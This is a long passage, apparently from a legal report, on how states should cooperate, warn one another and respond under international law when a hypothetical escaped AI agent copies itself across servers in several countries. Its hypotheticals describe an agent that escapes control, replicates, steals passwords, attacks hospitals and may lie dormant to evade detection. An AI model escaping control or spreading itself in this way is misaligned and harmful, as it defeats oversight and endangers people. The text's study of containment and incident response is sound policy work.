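Governments might claim urgency too readily. In February 2011, after work on its road had begun, Costa Rica declared an emergency over a territorial dispute with Nicaragua. The court held that Costa Rica had not shown an emergency that justified skipping the assessment, partly because the road would take years to finish. It did not decide whether a real emergency would have excused Costa Rica. A court would therefore probably examine the facts as well as the government's description of them.

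A government deciding whether to act before consulting affected states should consider how much harm the agent could do in the time a short telephone call takes, and whether the government can reverse the measure. Disconnecting a server is usually easy to reverse, so a government can do it before calling. Deleting the only record of what an agent stole is irreversible, so a government should do it without consulting first only if there is no other way to stop serious harm.

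### Shutting down a shared cloud service

Suppose copies of an escaped agent are running in a South Korean data center that also stores patient records for hospitals in Vietnam. Switching off the whole service would stop those copies, but doctors in Vietnam would lose access to the records. South Korea knows where the copies are, but it needs to learn from Vietnam whether the hospitals have backups and how long they need to switch to paper.

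South Korea should first disconnect the machines where it has found copies of the agent, then call Vietnam before shutting down anything else. The hospitals might need only half an hour to print the records of patients in intensive care. If the agent is spreading too fast to wait that long, South Korea can shut down the service at once and consult Vietnam about which systems to restore first.

The law is less certain here because the harm to the hospitals would come from the response rather than the agent. The ILC articles mainly concern the risks of the original activity. *Lake Lanoux* supports a broader duty, since France had to consider every Spanish interest that its works might affect, but that duty came from the 1866 treaty. Even so, a government that must discuss the damage done by an agent should arguably also have to discuss the damage done by its own shutdown.

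### Publishing the incident

An early announcement helps victims who have not yet been identified, but it can also reveal a flaw to criminals before anyone has repaired it. Two governments could disagree about the timing, much as Australian officials feared that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach too early.

The two states should consult mainly about the timing and the technical details. Article 13 requires states to inform the public likely to be affected, so neither should keep the whole incident secret just because it is embarrassing. For example, South Korea could agree to give Vietnam 24 hours to repair a flaw, publish a general warning in the meantime, and release the details later. If Vietnam kept asking for more time without giving a reason, South Korea could publish anyway.

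Vietnam also has duties to its own public. Under the commission's commentary, a state notified of a risky activity should inform the people likely to be affected before it replies. In an emergency, the state should release that information as soon as people can use it to protect themselves.

### Preserving evidence or deleting copies

A running copy of an agent may contain the best evidence of what the agent did, such as stolen passwords, a list of targets or instructions from another copy. If South Korea deletes the copy, Vietnam may never learn which patient records the agent took. But the agent may attack someone else if South Korea leaves the copy running to study it.

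The government can often avoid this choice by cutting the copy off from the network, saving the contents of the machine's memory and disks, and then deleting it. Before the deletion, it should ask affected states what they need, because they may need details that its own investigators would consider unimportant. For example, a bank might need the exact time of a login to work out which payments to reverse.

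Each government still decides what happens on its own territory. If Vietnam wants to keep a copy running to trace the others and South Korea wants every copy deleted, Vietnam does not need South Korea's permission. But Vietnam would have to consider the danger to South Korea, and if the copy escaped again, it would be responsible for any failure to take reasonable care.

### Letting the developer resume testing

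Once a government has contained the escape, it seldom has a good reason to let the company restart its tests before consulting anyone. Allowing a restart is much like approving a new project, so the procedure in Articles 8 to 11 fits it well. The government should assess what went wrong, send the assessment to the countries that the agent reached, and wait for their replies. OpenAI's restart in July, days before the Hugging Face breach, shows the danger of moving too quickly.

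*Pulp Mills* is a useful precedent because companies will want to restart gradually. Calling a restart a preparatory trial should make no difference if the same agents run with the same internet access. Checking the repaired system without running an agent would be easier to defend, since it creates little risk and may provide information the other countries need.

Affected states would have at most six months to reply, but they could answer in a few days if they received a clear assessment. The full six months would be a very long pause for an AI company, which might release several models in that time. States should consider what the tests are for. If the company is checking whether a model is safe to release, a long suspension could leave people less safe, especially if the company released the model without finishing the tests.

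The procedure also assumes that the government has the power to authorize or refuse the activity. Where companies can test models without a license, the government may have no legal way to keep its promise of a pause. It would then need a law that lets it stop testing after an escape, or at least a binding commitment from the company.

If the talks fail, South Korea can still allow the tests to resume. But it will have Vietnam's written objections, and if an agent escapes in the way Vietnam predicted, South Korea will find it very hard to argue that the escape was unforeseeable.

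## Cooperating to stop the activity and limit the harm

If copies of an AI agent are running in several countries, shutting them all down takes several governments, because each can usually give orders only on its own territory. International law requires those governments to cooperate, but it mostly leaves each free to decide how much help to give.

### The duty to cooperate and plan ahead

Article 4 of the International Law Commission's prevention articles requires the state of origin and the states likely to be affected to cooperate in good faith to prevent significant harm, or at least minimize the risk. Where necessary, they must also ask international organizations for help. The commission noted that an affected state may know better than anyone where it is most vulnerable. Vietnam, for example, would know which of its hospitals could not manage without their computers. The commission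 encouraged other states to cooperate too but imposed no legal obligation on them, so a country with excellent AI specialists could decline to help in an emergency that did not affect it.

Article 16 requires the state of origin to prepare contingency plans before anything goes wrong, where appropriate together with the states likely to be affected and international organizations. The commission thought joint commissions were the best bodies to draw up these plans. It based the article on the 1997 Watercourses Convention, which requires such plans only "when necessary". UN Watercourses Convention's *Article 28* explains that some rivers do not justify the effort and expense. Article 16 drops that exception, so a country with several AI laboratories would need a plan even if it thought an escape unlikely.

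An escaped AI agent could end up running almost anywhere, so the government of an AI company's home country would do better to plan with the countries that host most of the world's rented servers than with neighboring countries.

Researchers have started to work out what such plans need. A 2025 RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, covers detection, escalation and containment. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) compares sudden AI harms, such as attacks on critical systems, to financial crises. Governments have strong incentives to act alone in these emergencies, but the damage from a fragmented response soon becomes obvious.

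Under the EU Civil Protection Mechanism, one of Tran's models, member states can decline most requests for help, but they must normally send the teams they have registered in a common pool unless they have an emergency of their own. Tran slightly overstates this duty by describing the mechanism as obliging members to activate support quickly. A similar pool would suit AI escapes, since few people have the right skills and many of those who do work for private companies. The EU's Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, already creates a reserve of private cybersecurity firms that member states can call on after a major incident.

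### What the tribunal ordered in the MOX Plant case

In 2001 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea turned a general duty to cooperate into specific orders. Britain had authorized a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, to make new reactor fuel from spent nuclear fuel. Ireland feared radioactive pollution and started an arbitration. Before the arbitrators were in place, it asked the tribunal to make Britain suspend the authorization. Britain replied that any risk of pollution was "infinitesimally small".

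The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Order in the MOX Plant Case* (2001) rejected Ireland's request for a suspension because the matter was not urgent enough to justify one before the arbitrators took over. But the judges unanimously ordered both countries to consult at once, exchange further information about the plant's possible effects on the Irish Sea, monitor those effects, and devise measures against pollution where appropriate. Each country had two weeks to submit a first report.

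The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea called the duty to cooperate a fundamental principle in preventing marine pollution, under both the Law of the Sea Convention and general international law. The International Court of Justice likewise treated the duty to cooperate in protecting the environment as customary law in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change.

The order helps affected states that have little information. Ireland obtained a right to information without proving that the plant would do serious harm. By the same reasoning, Vietnam could demand South Korea's information about an escaped agent before knowing how much damage the agent had done. But the order did not stop the plant. Ireland withdrew its case in 2007, after the EU's highest court ruled that Ireland should not have sued another member state outside the EU's courts.

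### Responding to an accident under the 2006 principles

The International Law Commission's 2006 principles on the allocation of loss mainly concern compensation, but Principle 5 covers what the states involved should do after an accident. The state of origin must notify other states and ensure an appropriate response, using the best available science and technology. It should also consult the affected states and seek their cooperation. The affected states must take all feasible measures to reduce the damage.

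The commission expected the operator to act first, because it usually knows most about the accident. If the operator cannot cope, the state of origin has to arrange the response itself, and it may recover reasonable costs from the operator later. The response should not wait for a finding of fault. After an AI escape, South Korea could order the company to contact every hosting provider involved, and send government specialists if the company had too few staff.

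An affected state that does nothing may also recover less compensation. In a 1997 case between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice observed that, under the principle that an injured state must limit its own losses, a state could not claim compensation for damage it could have avoided. Vietnam would therefore struggle to recover the cost of a break-in with stolen passwords that it had known about for days, as Australia might have after overlooking OpenAI's email.

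The principles are not binding. They cover the same kinds of activity as the prevention articles, so they have the same problem with software.

### The nuclear Assistance Convention

In September 1986, governments adopted the United Nations' *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1987) alongside the Early Notification Convention. It covers practical help, such as experts, equipment and medical treatment. Any party that needs help may ask another party directly or go through the IAEA, whether or not the accident happened on its own territory.

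Nobody has to provide the help. A party that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can assist, and on what terms, and tell the requesting state. Parties must also, within their capabilities, tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could make available. The treaty's main advantage is therefore speed, because it settles most of the practical arguments before an accident:

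| Question | Answer, unless the states agree otherwise |
|---|---|
| Who directs the help? | The requesting state, within its territory; the assisting side keeps immediate supervision of its own staff and equipment |
| Who pays? | The requesting state, unless the assisting side offers some or all of the help free |
| Who handles claims if the helpers cause damage? | The requesting state, except for willful misconduct |
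| What about confidential information? | Both sides protect it and use it only for the assistance |
| Who can end the help? | Either side can request this in writing, after consultation |

A state deciding whether to help for free must consider where the accident originated and the needs of developing countries, among other things. It would be strange if Vietnam had to pay South Korean engineers to remove a South Korean company's AI agent. An AI treaty could instead require the state of origin to pay.

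The rule on claims covers damage that helpers do while assisting, such as deleting the wrong patient records. It does not stop the requesting state from claiming compensation for the original accident. Without protection of this kind, a company's engineers might refuse to work on a foreign hospital's computers. Parties can opt out of the rule altogether, or only for gross negligence.

States are still joining the *Convention on assistance in the case of a nuclear accident*. The Dutch government's record in Verdragenbank lists Liberia as joining in 2024 and Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan in 2025. No comparable treaty covers AI, so governments would have to negotiate costs, legal immunity and access to data while an escaped AI agent was still spreading.

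### The disaster articles and the Manila conference

In 2016, the International Law Commission completed 18 draft articles on protecting people in disasters. The articles define a disaster by its effects, such as widespread loss of life or large-scale material damage that seriously disrupts society. If an AI agent shut down a country's power grid for a week, that could qualify as a disaster, but stealing passwords would not.

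The draft articles go further than the Assistance Convention in two ways. If a disaster clearly exceeds a state's capacity to respond, that state has a duty to seek outside help. Other states need its consent before they can assist, but it may not withhold that consent arbitrarily. Both rules would matter if copies of an AI agent were running in a country that could not remove them and was unwilling to admit it. Several governments have objected to making it a duty to seek help.

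The articles are not yet legally binding (International Disability Alliance, *Plain language summary*, 2026), but governments are trying to turn them into a treaty. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly decided that governments should finish the treaty by the end of 2027 (WEDO, *Towards a Legally Binding Convention on the Protection of Persons*, 2026). A working group then combined the commission's text with amendments that governments had proposed. A preparatory committee met in New York from August 31 to September 4, 2026, to send the combined text to a treaty conference. Syria took part in the talks for the first time (Alzuhairi, *Syria joins UN talks on landmark disaster protection convention*, 2026).

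The United Nations says the conference will meet in Manila from January 25 to February 12, 2027, and for two more weeks in August if necessary. The conference could still remove the duty to seek help from the text. If the duty remains, it will probably be the first general treaty rule requiring a state to admit that it cannot manage an emergency alone.

### Cyber norms and cybercrime treaties

Under norm 13(h) of the UN's voluntary cyber norms, states should respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack through computer networks. They should also respond to requests to reduce malicious activity coming from their own territory, which overlaps with norm 13(c). The UN experts explained in 2021 that a state asked for help should offer whatever is within its capacity and reasonable to provide.

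The text of norm 13(h) is more demanding than the Assistance Convention, which lets a state refuse even if it could easily help. But the norm is voluntary, and it covers only critical infrastructure and "malicious" acts. A government that wanted to avoid helping could argue that an escaped agent has no malice.

Most binding rules on cyber cooperation are in criminal law. The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires its roughly 80 parties to help one another preserve computer data and investigate offenses. Its main offenses require intent, so if nobody meant an AI agent to break into a server, prosecutors may have no crime to investigate, and the usual cooperation procedures may not be available.

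| Source | Is it binding? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Customary duty to cooperate | Yes, at least for environmental harm | Good-faith cooperation, but no particular amount of help |
| ILC Articles 4 and 16 | Only as far as custom contains the same rules | Cooperation and contingency plans |
| 2006 principles | No | Response measures by both sides |
| Law of the Sea Convention | Yes, for its parties, on marine matters | Cooperation, which a tribunal can make specific |
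| Assistance Convention | Yes, for its parties, on nuclear and radiological emergencies | A prompt answer to requests |
| Disaster articles | No | Seeking help when national capacity runs out |
| UN norm 13(h) | No | A response to appropriate requests |
| Budapest Convention | Yes, for its parties, on criminal matters | Help with preserving data and investigating offenses |

None of the binding texts clearly requires a state to send engineers to another country after an AI escape. A state's duty to act on its own territory is much stronger. If the territory principle covers the activity, a government that knows a copy of the AI is attacking foreign hospitals from its territory must take reasonable steps to stop it, even if nobody has asked for help.

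### A joint response in several countries

Suppose the escaped South Korean agent has copies in Vietnam and Finland, and the Finnish copy runs on an American cloud company's machines. The Permanent Court of International Justice also held in *Lotus* that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. South Korean investigators therefore cannot log in to the server in Finland on their own authority, even if they know the password.

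South Korea can start by using its legal power to demand the company's logs, which may show where the copies went. It can then ask Finland and Vietnam to look for copies on servers there. A hosting company may agree to search its own machines, but if it refuses, normally only the host country's authorities can force it to hand over records. The American cloud company is an exception, because a 2018 US law lets American authorities demand data that American companies store abroad. Going through American authorities might be the fastest route, although Finland would reasonably expect to be notified.

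Suspending the account may not require government action. Most hosting contracts allow the company to cut off a customer whose machine is attacking others, so a telephone call from Seoul could be enough. If the company refuses, Finland can act if it has a suitable law. The account may belong to an innocent customer, such as a dentist whose password the agent stole. Finnish law would determine whether the dentist could object to the suspension and whether anyone owed compensation for cancelled appointments.

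Police have already coordinated a shutdown of this kind. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took over the servers behind Emotet, a criminal network of infected computers. They coordinated through the EU's police and judicial agencies, but each country dealt with the servers on its own territory. The case is encouraging, but the servers stayed where they were and investigators had about two years to prepare, which they might not have with an AI agent.

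Whoever issued the stolen credentials has to cancel them. A Vietnamese hospital can cancel its own credentials, and if it does not, Vietnam is the state that can order it to. If the agent stole keys to an American online service, the American provider can disable them for users everywhere. Many governments, however, have no power to order a private company to change its passwords. By contrast, Australia's critical infrastructure law lets the government direct companies to act during a serious cyber incident and, as a last resort, intervene in their systems. Article 5 of the prevention articles requires states to pass the laws they need to carry out their duties, so a state could not easily excuse a failure to act by saying it lacked this power.

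Recognition data, such as file fingerprints and server addresses, will come from more than one country. South Korea can order its company to provide information about the original agent, while Finland controls what its authorities release about the copy they found. Each government should say whether others may pass its data on to private companies, since a hospital's security contractor may need it more than a foreign ministry does. The Assistance Convention's confidentiality rule would be a sensible default, because it would let recipients use the data to find the agent but not to study a competitor's model.

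Governments may also be tempted to delete all the copies from one place. In 2019, French police took over a server in France that controlled the Retadup malware and used it to make the malware delete itself from more than 850,000 computers, mostly in Latin America. This was less intrusive than breaking into the computers, because they contacted the server themselves, but the police still changed what was running on computers in other countries. An AI agent that works independently may have no central server to seize, and deleting it remotely could damage a system it is using, such as a hospital's. The affected countries should therefore agree to a remote deletion before anyone attempts it.

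Confirming that no copies remain is probably the hardest step. Finland cannot vouch for servers in Vietnam, so each government has to report on its own territory. The state that sent the main warnings could collect the reports. Verma warns that detection has fallen behind AI capabilities, so a government that finds no copies may have missed them because its tools are poor.

The World Health Organization normally declares the end of an Ebola outbreak 42 days after the last possible exposure to a known case, which is twice the disease's maximum incubation period. It is harder to decide when an AI incident is over, because a copy of an agent can stay dormant for any length of time. Governments could still agree on a fixed period without new activity, after which they would end emergency measures but keep searching for the agent's fingerprints. Announcing that they had found no copies for 60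 days would be more honest than announcing that none existed.

### When the host state refuses or cannot act

Suppose one copy is attacking Vietnamese hospitals from a server in a country whose government will not shut it down. Vietnam can block traffic from the server on its own networks, ask the hosting company's suppliers to cut it off, or reduce voluntary aid to the host state, all without anybody's permission. These measures may be unfriendly, but they are lawful. If they fail, Vietnam may consider a measure that is normally unlawful, such as breaking into the server to disable it.

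Countermeasures could justify this only if the host state has broken international law. A government that knows about the attack and could easily stop it, but doesn't, has arguably breached its duty of due diligence. If it lacks the skills or equipment, it may not have breached this duty, which requires only reasonable efforts. Its position would be weaker if it turned down competent help, because a reasonable government in that situation would accept the help.

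The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set further limits. Vietnam would have to demand that the host state comply and offer to negotiate, although it could first take urgent measures to protect its rights. The response must be proportionate, reversible as far as possible, and aimed at making the host state comply. Suspending a trade concession until the server is shut down clearly has that aim. Disabling the server directly is harder to reconcile with it, because Vietnam would be acting in the host state's place instead of pressing it to act.

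A state that denies having a general duty of due diligence would have particular trouble with this argument. If an AI agent attacked American hospitals from abroad, the United States would have to explain which rule the host state had broken by failing to stop it. Estonia has argued that other states may take countermeasures on a victim's behalf, but France has argued that they may not.

A state can plead *necessity* even if the host state has done nothing wrong, so the plea is more useful when the host state is unable to act. Under Article 25 of the same articles, the measure must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. A state that contributed to the danger cannot rely on necessity. This could exclude South Korea if it had failed to regulate the company, while Vietnam could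 still qualify.

In the commission's best-known example, the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in March 1967, outside British territorial waters, and spilled oil. After attempts to save the ship failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested. Disabling a server that is about to shut down intensive care units would be a reasonable parallel, provided the server did not also run something vital in the host state.

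Courts have been much stricter than that example suggests. In the Danube case, Hungary argued that ecological necessity allowed it to abandon its part of the dam project. The International Court of Justice accepted that customary law allows a plea of necessity but rejected Hungary's, partly because the dangers were uncertain and Hungary had other ways to deal with them. Vietnam would face similar questions. If the hosting company would have suspended the account when asked, breaking into the server was not Vietnam's only option. Even if its plea succeeded, Vietnam might still owe compensation for the damage.

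### The debate over force

Neither countermeasures nor necessity would justify bombing the data center. The UN Charter bans the use of force between states except in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorization. An agent would have to cause deaths or destruction on a large scale before its activity resembled an armed attack, and even then the law is unclear. In the 2003 *Oil Platforms* case between Iran and the United States, the International Court of Justice considered whether mines in the Persian Gulf had been aimed at American ships. An AI agent that nobody had aimed at a target would fit this idea of an attack poorly.

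The United States and some of its allies argue that a state may use force in self-defense in a country whose government is "unwilling or unable" to stop armed groups there. They relied on it against the Islamic State in Syria from 2014. Other governments, including Mexico and Brazil, have questioned the argument because a powerful state could decide for itself that a weaker one had failed. Extending it to AI would make that problem worse, since outsiders may be unable to tell an escaped agent from one that its operator still controls.

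Some writers on AI would accept the use of force anyway. In a 2023 Time article, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an international ban on training very powerful models and said countries should be ready to bomb data centers that violated it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expected states to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centers. These are strategic arguments that concern dangerous AI projects more than escaped copies. Bombing is also a poor way to stop an agent that can copy itself, because it destroys only one location and perhaps the evidence of where the other copies went.

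The Security Council could lawfully do much more than any single state. It could declare an AI escape a threat to international peace and order the host state to shut down the server. It has already applied that description to a danger with no attacker, the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. But most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States and China, and either country can veto such an order.

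## Secrecy, rival states and the new AI warning channels

The United States and China treat AI as a military and commercial asset and see each other as their main rival, so both have reasons to keep an AI escape secret. International law lets a state withhold some information, but probably not the fact that another country is in danger.

### What Article 14 lets a state withhold

Under Article 14 of the ILC prevention articles, the state of origin may withhold information that is vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, or that concerns intellectual property. It must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as possible under the circumstances.

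The International Law Commission described Article 14 as a narrow exception to Articles 8, 12 and 13, which cover notice of planned activities, the exchange of information and informing the public. It did not list Article 17, the rule on emergencies. It also explained that a state withholding details under Article 14 must still provide some information, including a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of harm the other state may suffer.

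A government could object that the text of Article 14 is not limited to those three articles, and that similar clauses elsewhere are broader. For example, the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the Law of Transboundary Aquifers*, which deal with shared groundwater, include a clause under which nothing in them obliges a state to provide information vital to its national defense or security. This exception presumably applies to their rule on emergencies too. But the clause also requires the state to provide as much information as possible, so a government could justify complete silence only by showing that it could not tell its neighbor anything useful, not even which server addresses to block, without endangering a vital interest.

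A state can warn others of a danger without disclosing its details. For example, a government can tell ships to stay out of a mined bay without saying how many mines are there or how they work. Albania could have given the British squadron this kind of warning without revealing anything about its coastal defenses.

The state of origin is not the only judge of what is vital under Article 14. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice distinguished between treaty clauses on measures "necessary" to protect a state's security and clauses on measures the state "considers necessary". Article 14 resembles the first kind, which a court can review more fully. In a 2008 case between Djibouti and France over a criminal file, the court accepted that France could withhold the file to protect its essential interests, but held that France had breached a treaty between them by giving no reasons.

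Courts still find it hard to check a claim of secrecy without seeing the secret. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain refused to produce some of its naval orders, and the court drew no conclusion against Britain from the refusal. An affected state should therefore not count on a court to order disclosure later.

### Model weights, software flaws and military systems

| Information | What a state could withhold | What it should still send |
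|---|---|---|
| Model weights and methods | The weights, the code and the way the company trained the model | File fingerprints, the agent's abilities and the hardware it needs |
| Unpatched software flaws | Instructions for exploiting the flaw | The product concerned and temporary ways to protect it |
| Military or intelligence systems | The system's purpose and target, and perhaps who ran it | Signs for recognizing the agent and ways to stop it |

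An affected state needs to recognize the agent, and a file fingerprint lets it do that without revealing how the model works, so it rarely needs the model's weights. But if the agent carries its own weights, a state that finds a copy can get them too. If an American company's agent copied itself to a server in Shanghai, for example, a useful warning would tell the Chinese authorities where to find one of the company's most valuable models, and they could keep the model after shutting the agent down.

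Space law partly answers a similar problem. Under a 1968 agreement, a state that finds another country's space object on its territory must return it if the launching authority asks. China could promise to return or delete an escaped model, but nobody could confirm that it had not kept a copy. This is probably the hardest case for Article 14 because the warning would expose a real industrial secret. The United States could warn the hospitals under attack without giving the server's location, but the copy would then keep running. If lives were at risk, protecting a company's product would be a poor reason to withhold the location.

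Software flaws require a different compromise. Whoever finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately, gives it time to prepare a fix, and then publishes the details. In the meantime, a government can tell other states to switch off a feature or disconnect a product. The UN's voluntary cyber norm 13(j) encourages states to report flaws responsibly and share remedies.

Governments may also have their own reasons to keep a flaw secret. For years, the US National Security Agency (NSA) used a flaw in Windows for spying. It told Microsoft after learning that somebody had stolen its attack tool, EternalBlue, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. The tool appeared online in April, and the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks used it in the following months. The NSA's warning came late, but the agency could give it without revealing whom it had been spying on. Rival states also suspect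 each other of using flaws for spying. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, so an American official might assume that anything sent to a Chinese company would also reach Chinese intelligence.

Military and intelligence systems are the most likely to stay secret. Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, spread far beyond its target and had reached about 100,000 computers by September 2010. Journalists attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged it. A proper warning to India or Indonesia, where many of the infected computers were, would have exposed the operation. The program did little damage outside Iran, so the case for a duty to warn was weak. But an AI agent that escaped from a similar operation might keep looking for new targets.

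The nuclear convention leaves out weapons, but the ILC prevention articles contain no general exception for military activities. A government that wanted to hide its role could send the recognition data through a software company or a national computer emergency team without naming the source. This would not fully comply with Article 17 of the ILC articles, which requires states to share all relevant information, but it would protect people much better than saying nothing.

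### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first. The statement named no algorithms and left out the methods. It said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

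The American government had meanwhile briefed Britain. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), the British cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use. On December 2, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to the newer standards.

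No agent had escaped or attacked anyone, so this was a discovered danger rather than uncontrolled AI activity. The territory principle would not require the United States to warn other states, because the weak algorithms are used all over the world and the harm would come from whoever exploited them. Legally, the United States was more like a state that notices a danger it did not create, so its duty to warn was doubtful.

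The disclosure still shows how a government can issue a warning without revealing the details behind it. The government publicly told every country to move to the newer standards but did not explain how to attack the old ones. Britain received enough detail to check the claim, and the public warning was more credible because a second government could confirm it.

States without such a briefing were worse off. A bank in Kenya would know which standards were safe but not which of its systems to replace first. A rival government might also wonder whether the Americans were already using the weaknesses to read its messages. Even in friendly countries, the vagueness left people to guess what was broken. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that a widely used standard in online finance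 was unaffected. Naming the unaffected standards at the start would have revealed little to attackers and spared many people worry.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

In July 2026, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported plans for the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Afterwards Bessent told reporters that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026). Chinese state media mentioned only a discussion of issues "relating to AI". As Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, the proposal left out export controls on chips, which probably made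 it easier for China to accept.

Presidents Trump and Xi met at the White House on September 24. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis*. A few hours after they wrote, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that the two countries had agreed to establish a channel for "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The Chinese State Council published almost the same sentence but used "AI", and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

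Neither government has published a threshold for sending a notice. Bessent first spoke of effects on national security and later of serious incidents involving a country's own models. A large escape by self-replicating AI would fit both descriptions, but the breach of Australia's Medicare portal might not fit either. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

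Bessent's reference to a country's own models is a problem because it makes the developer's nationality the test. The older legal duties depend mainly on where the activity happens or who controls it. Anyone can download the leading Chinese models and run them abroad. If a company in Texas lost control of an agent built on a Chinese model, the logs would be in Texas and China might know nothing about the incident. In October, Bessent said of the Chinese, "I think that they didn't realize how powerful their open source models are" (The News International, *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*, 2026). The channel should therefore cover activity on a country's territory as well as its companies' models.

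The governments have confirmed the plan since September but added little detail. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel and would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The official Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records Xi's call for closer communication on AI security risks but does not mention the incident channel.

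The main AI result Bessent reported from Shenzhen was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that the presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel was working.

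A near miss this spring shows why the United States and China want a warning channel. American forces almost intercepted a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report, partly written by AI, falsely suggested that it carried materials for a nuclear weapons program. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials found the mistake, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). No AI system had escaped control in this case either. A channel would have helped only if the Americans had doubted the report enough to call and had then believed the Chinese answer.

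### The Paris Call and the Secretary-General's proposal

On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The text sets no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

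OpenAI has promised to share alerts but the US government has not, so France might hear about an escape in California before the US government does. The early warning would be useful to France, but if the agent had spread to other American companies' machines, France would still need the US government's help.

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a much broader global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Such a framework could give every state a point of contact and let an international body follow up unofficial reports, as the WHO does with outbreaks. But Guterres's term ends on December 31, 2026, so a successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

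On October 23, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). But The Straits Times reported that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted the United States to keep its lead.

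### Whether the new channels are evidence of custom

So far the channels give little support to a customary duty to warn, though they could give more. The September announcement is a promise to set up a means of communication. Even if legally binding, it does not clearly oblige either government to send a particular warning. The Paris Call does not clearly require particular warnings either, and companies' conduct under it is not state practice. The International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that private actors' conduct does not itself create custom, though it may be relevant when assessing what states do. An appeal by the Secretary-General is not state practice either, although governments' replies to it might be.

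Governments may be building warning channels because they accept a duty to warn each other and need a way to do it, or because they think no such duty exists and want to agree on something limited. The wording so far fits the second explanation better, since neither the White House nor the Chinese State Council referred to an existing legal obligation. The United States also did not withdraw its earlier position on due diligence.

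But a new agreement, like the UN's voluntary cyber norms, is weak evidence that states were previously free to stay silent. Governments protested about the Soviet silence over Chernobyl before they had a convention on reporting nuclear accidents.

How governments use the channels will be much better evidence. If the United States kept quiet about an escape, a Chinese complaint that the silence broke international law would count for more than a complaint that it went against the spirit of the summit. Sedensky quotes the consultant George Chen, who thinks the mechanism "sets a precedent that other countries may follow". That is a plausible political prediction, but they could copy the mechanism without accepting that the law requires it.

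A custom could also develop between the United States and China alone. In 1960, in a case between Portugal and India over access to Portuguese territories inside India, the International Court of Justice held that long practice between two states can create rights and duties for just those two. The practice in that case had lasted more than a century, so a few years of AI alerts would probably not be enough. A duty of this kind would also not entitle other states, such as Vietnam or Kenya, to warnings.

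Governments that want to leave open whether a duty to warn exists could add a sentence to any new agreement stating that it does not affect their existing obligations. This would take very little effort and would prevent other states from citing a voluntary channel as proof that there is no such duty.

### Crisis lines and accident agreements between rivals

Rival states have agreed to warn each other in the past, often after a crisis. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line. It carried written messages, partly because speech is easier to misunderstand. In June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* by mistake. The United States used the line to tell Moscow that the aircraft it was sending toward the ship were only investigating. Washington was explaining one movement that Soviet forces would see for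 themselves, not asking Moscow to trust American intentions in general.

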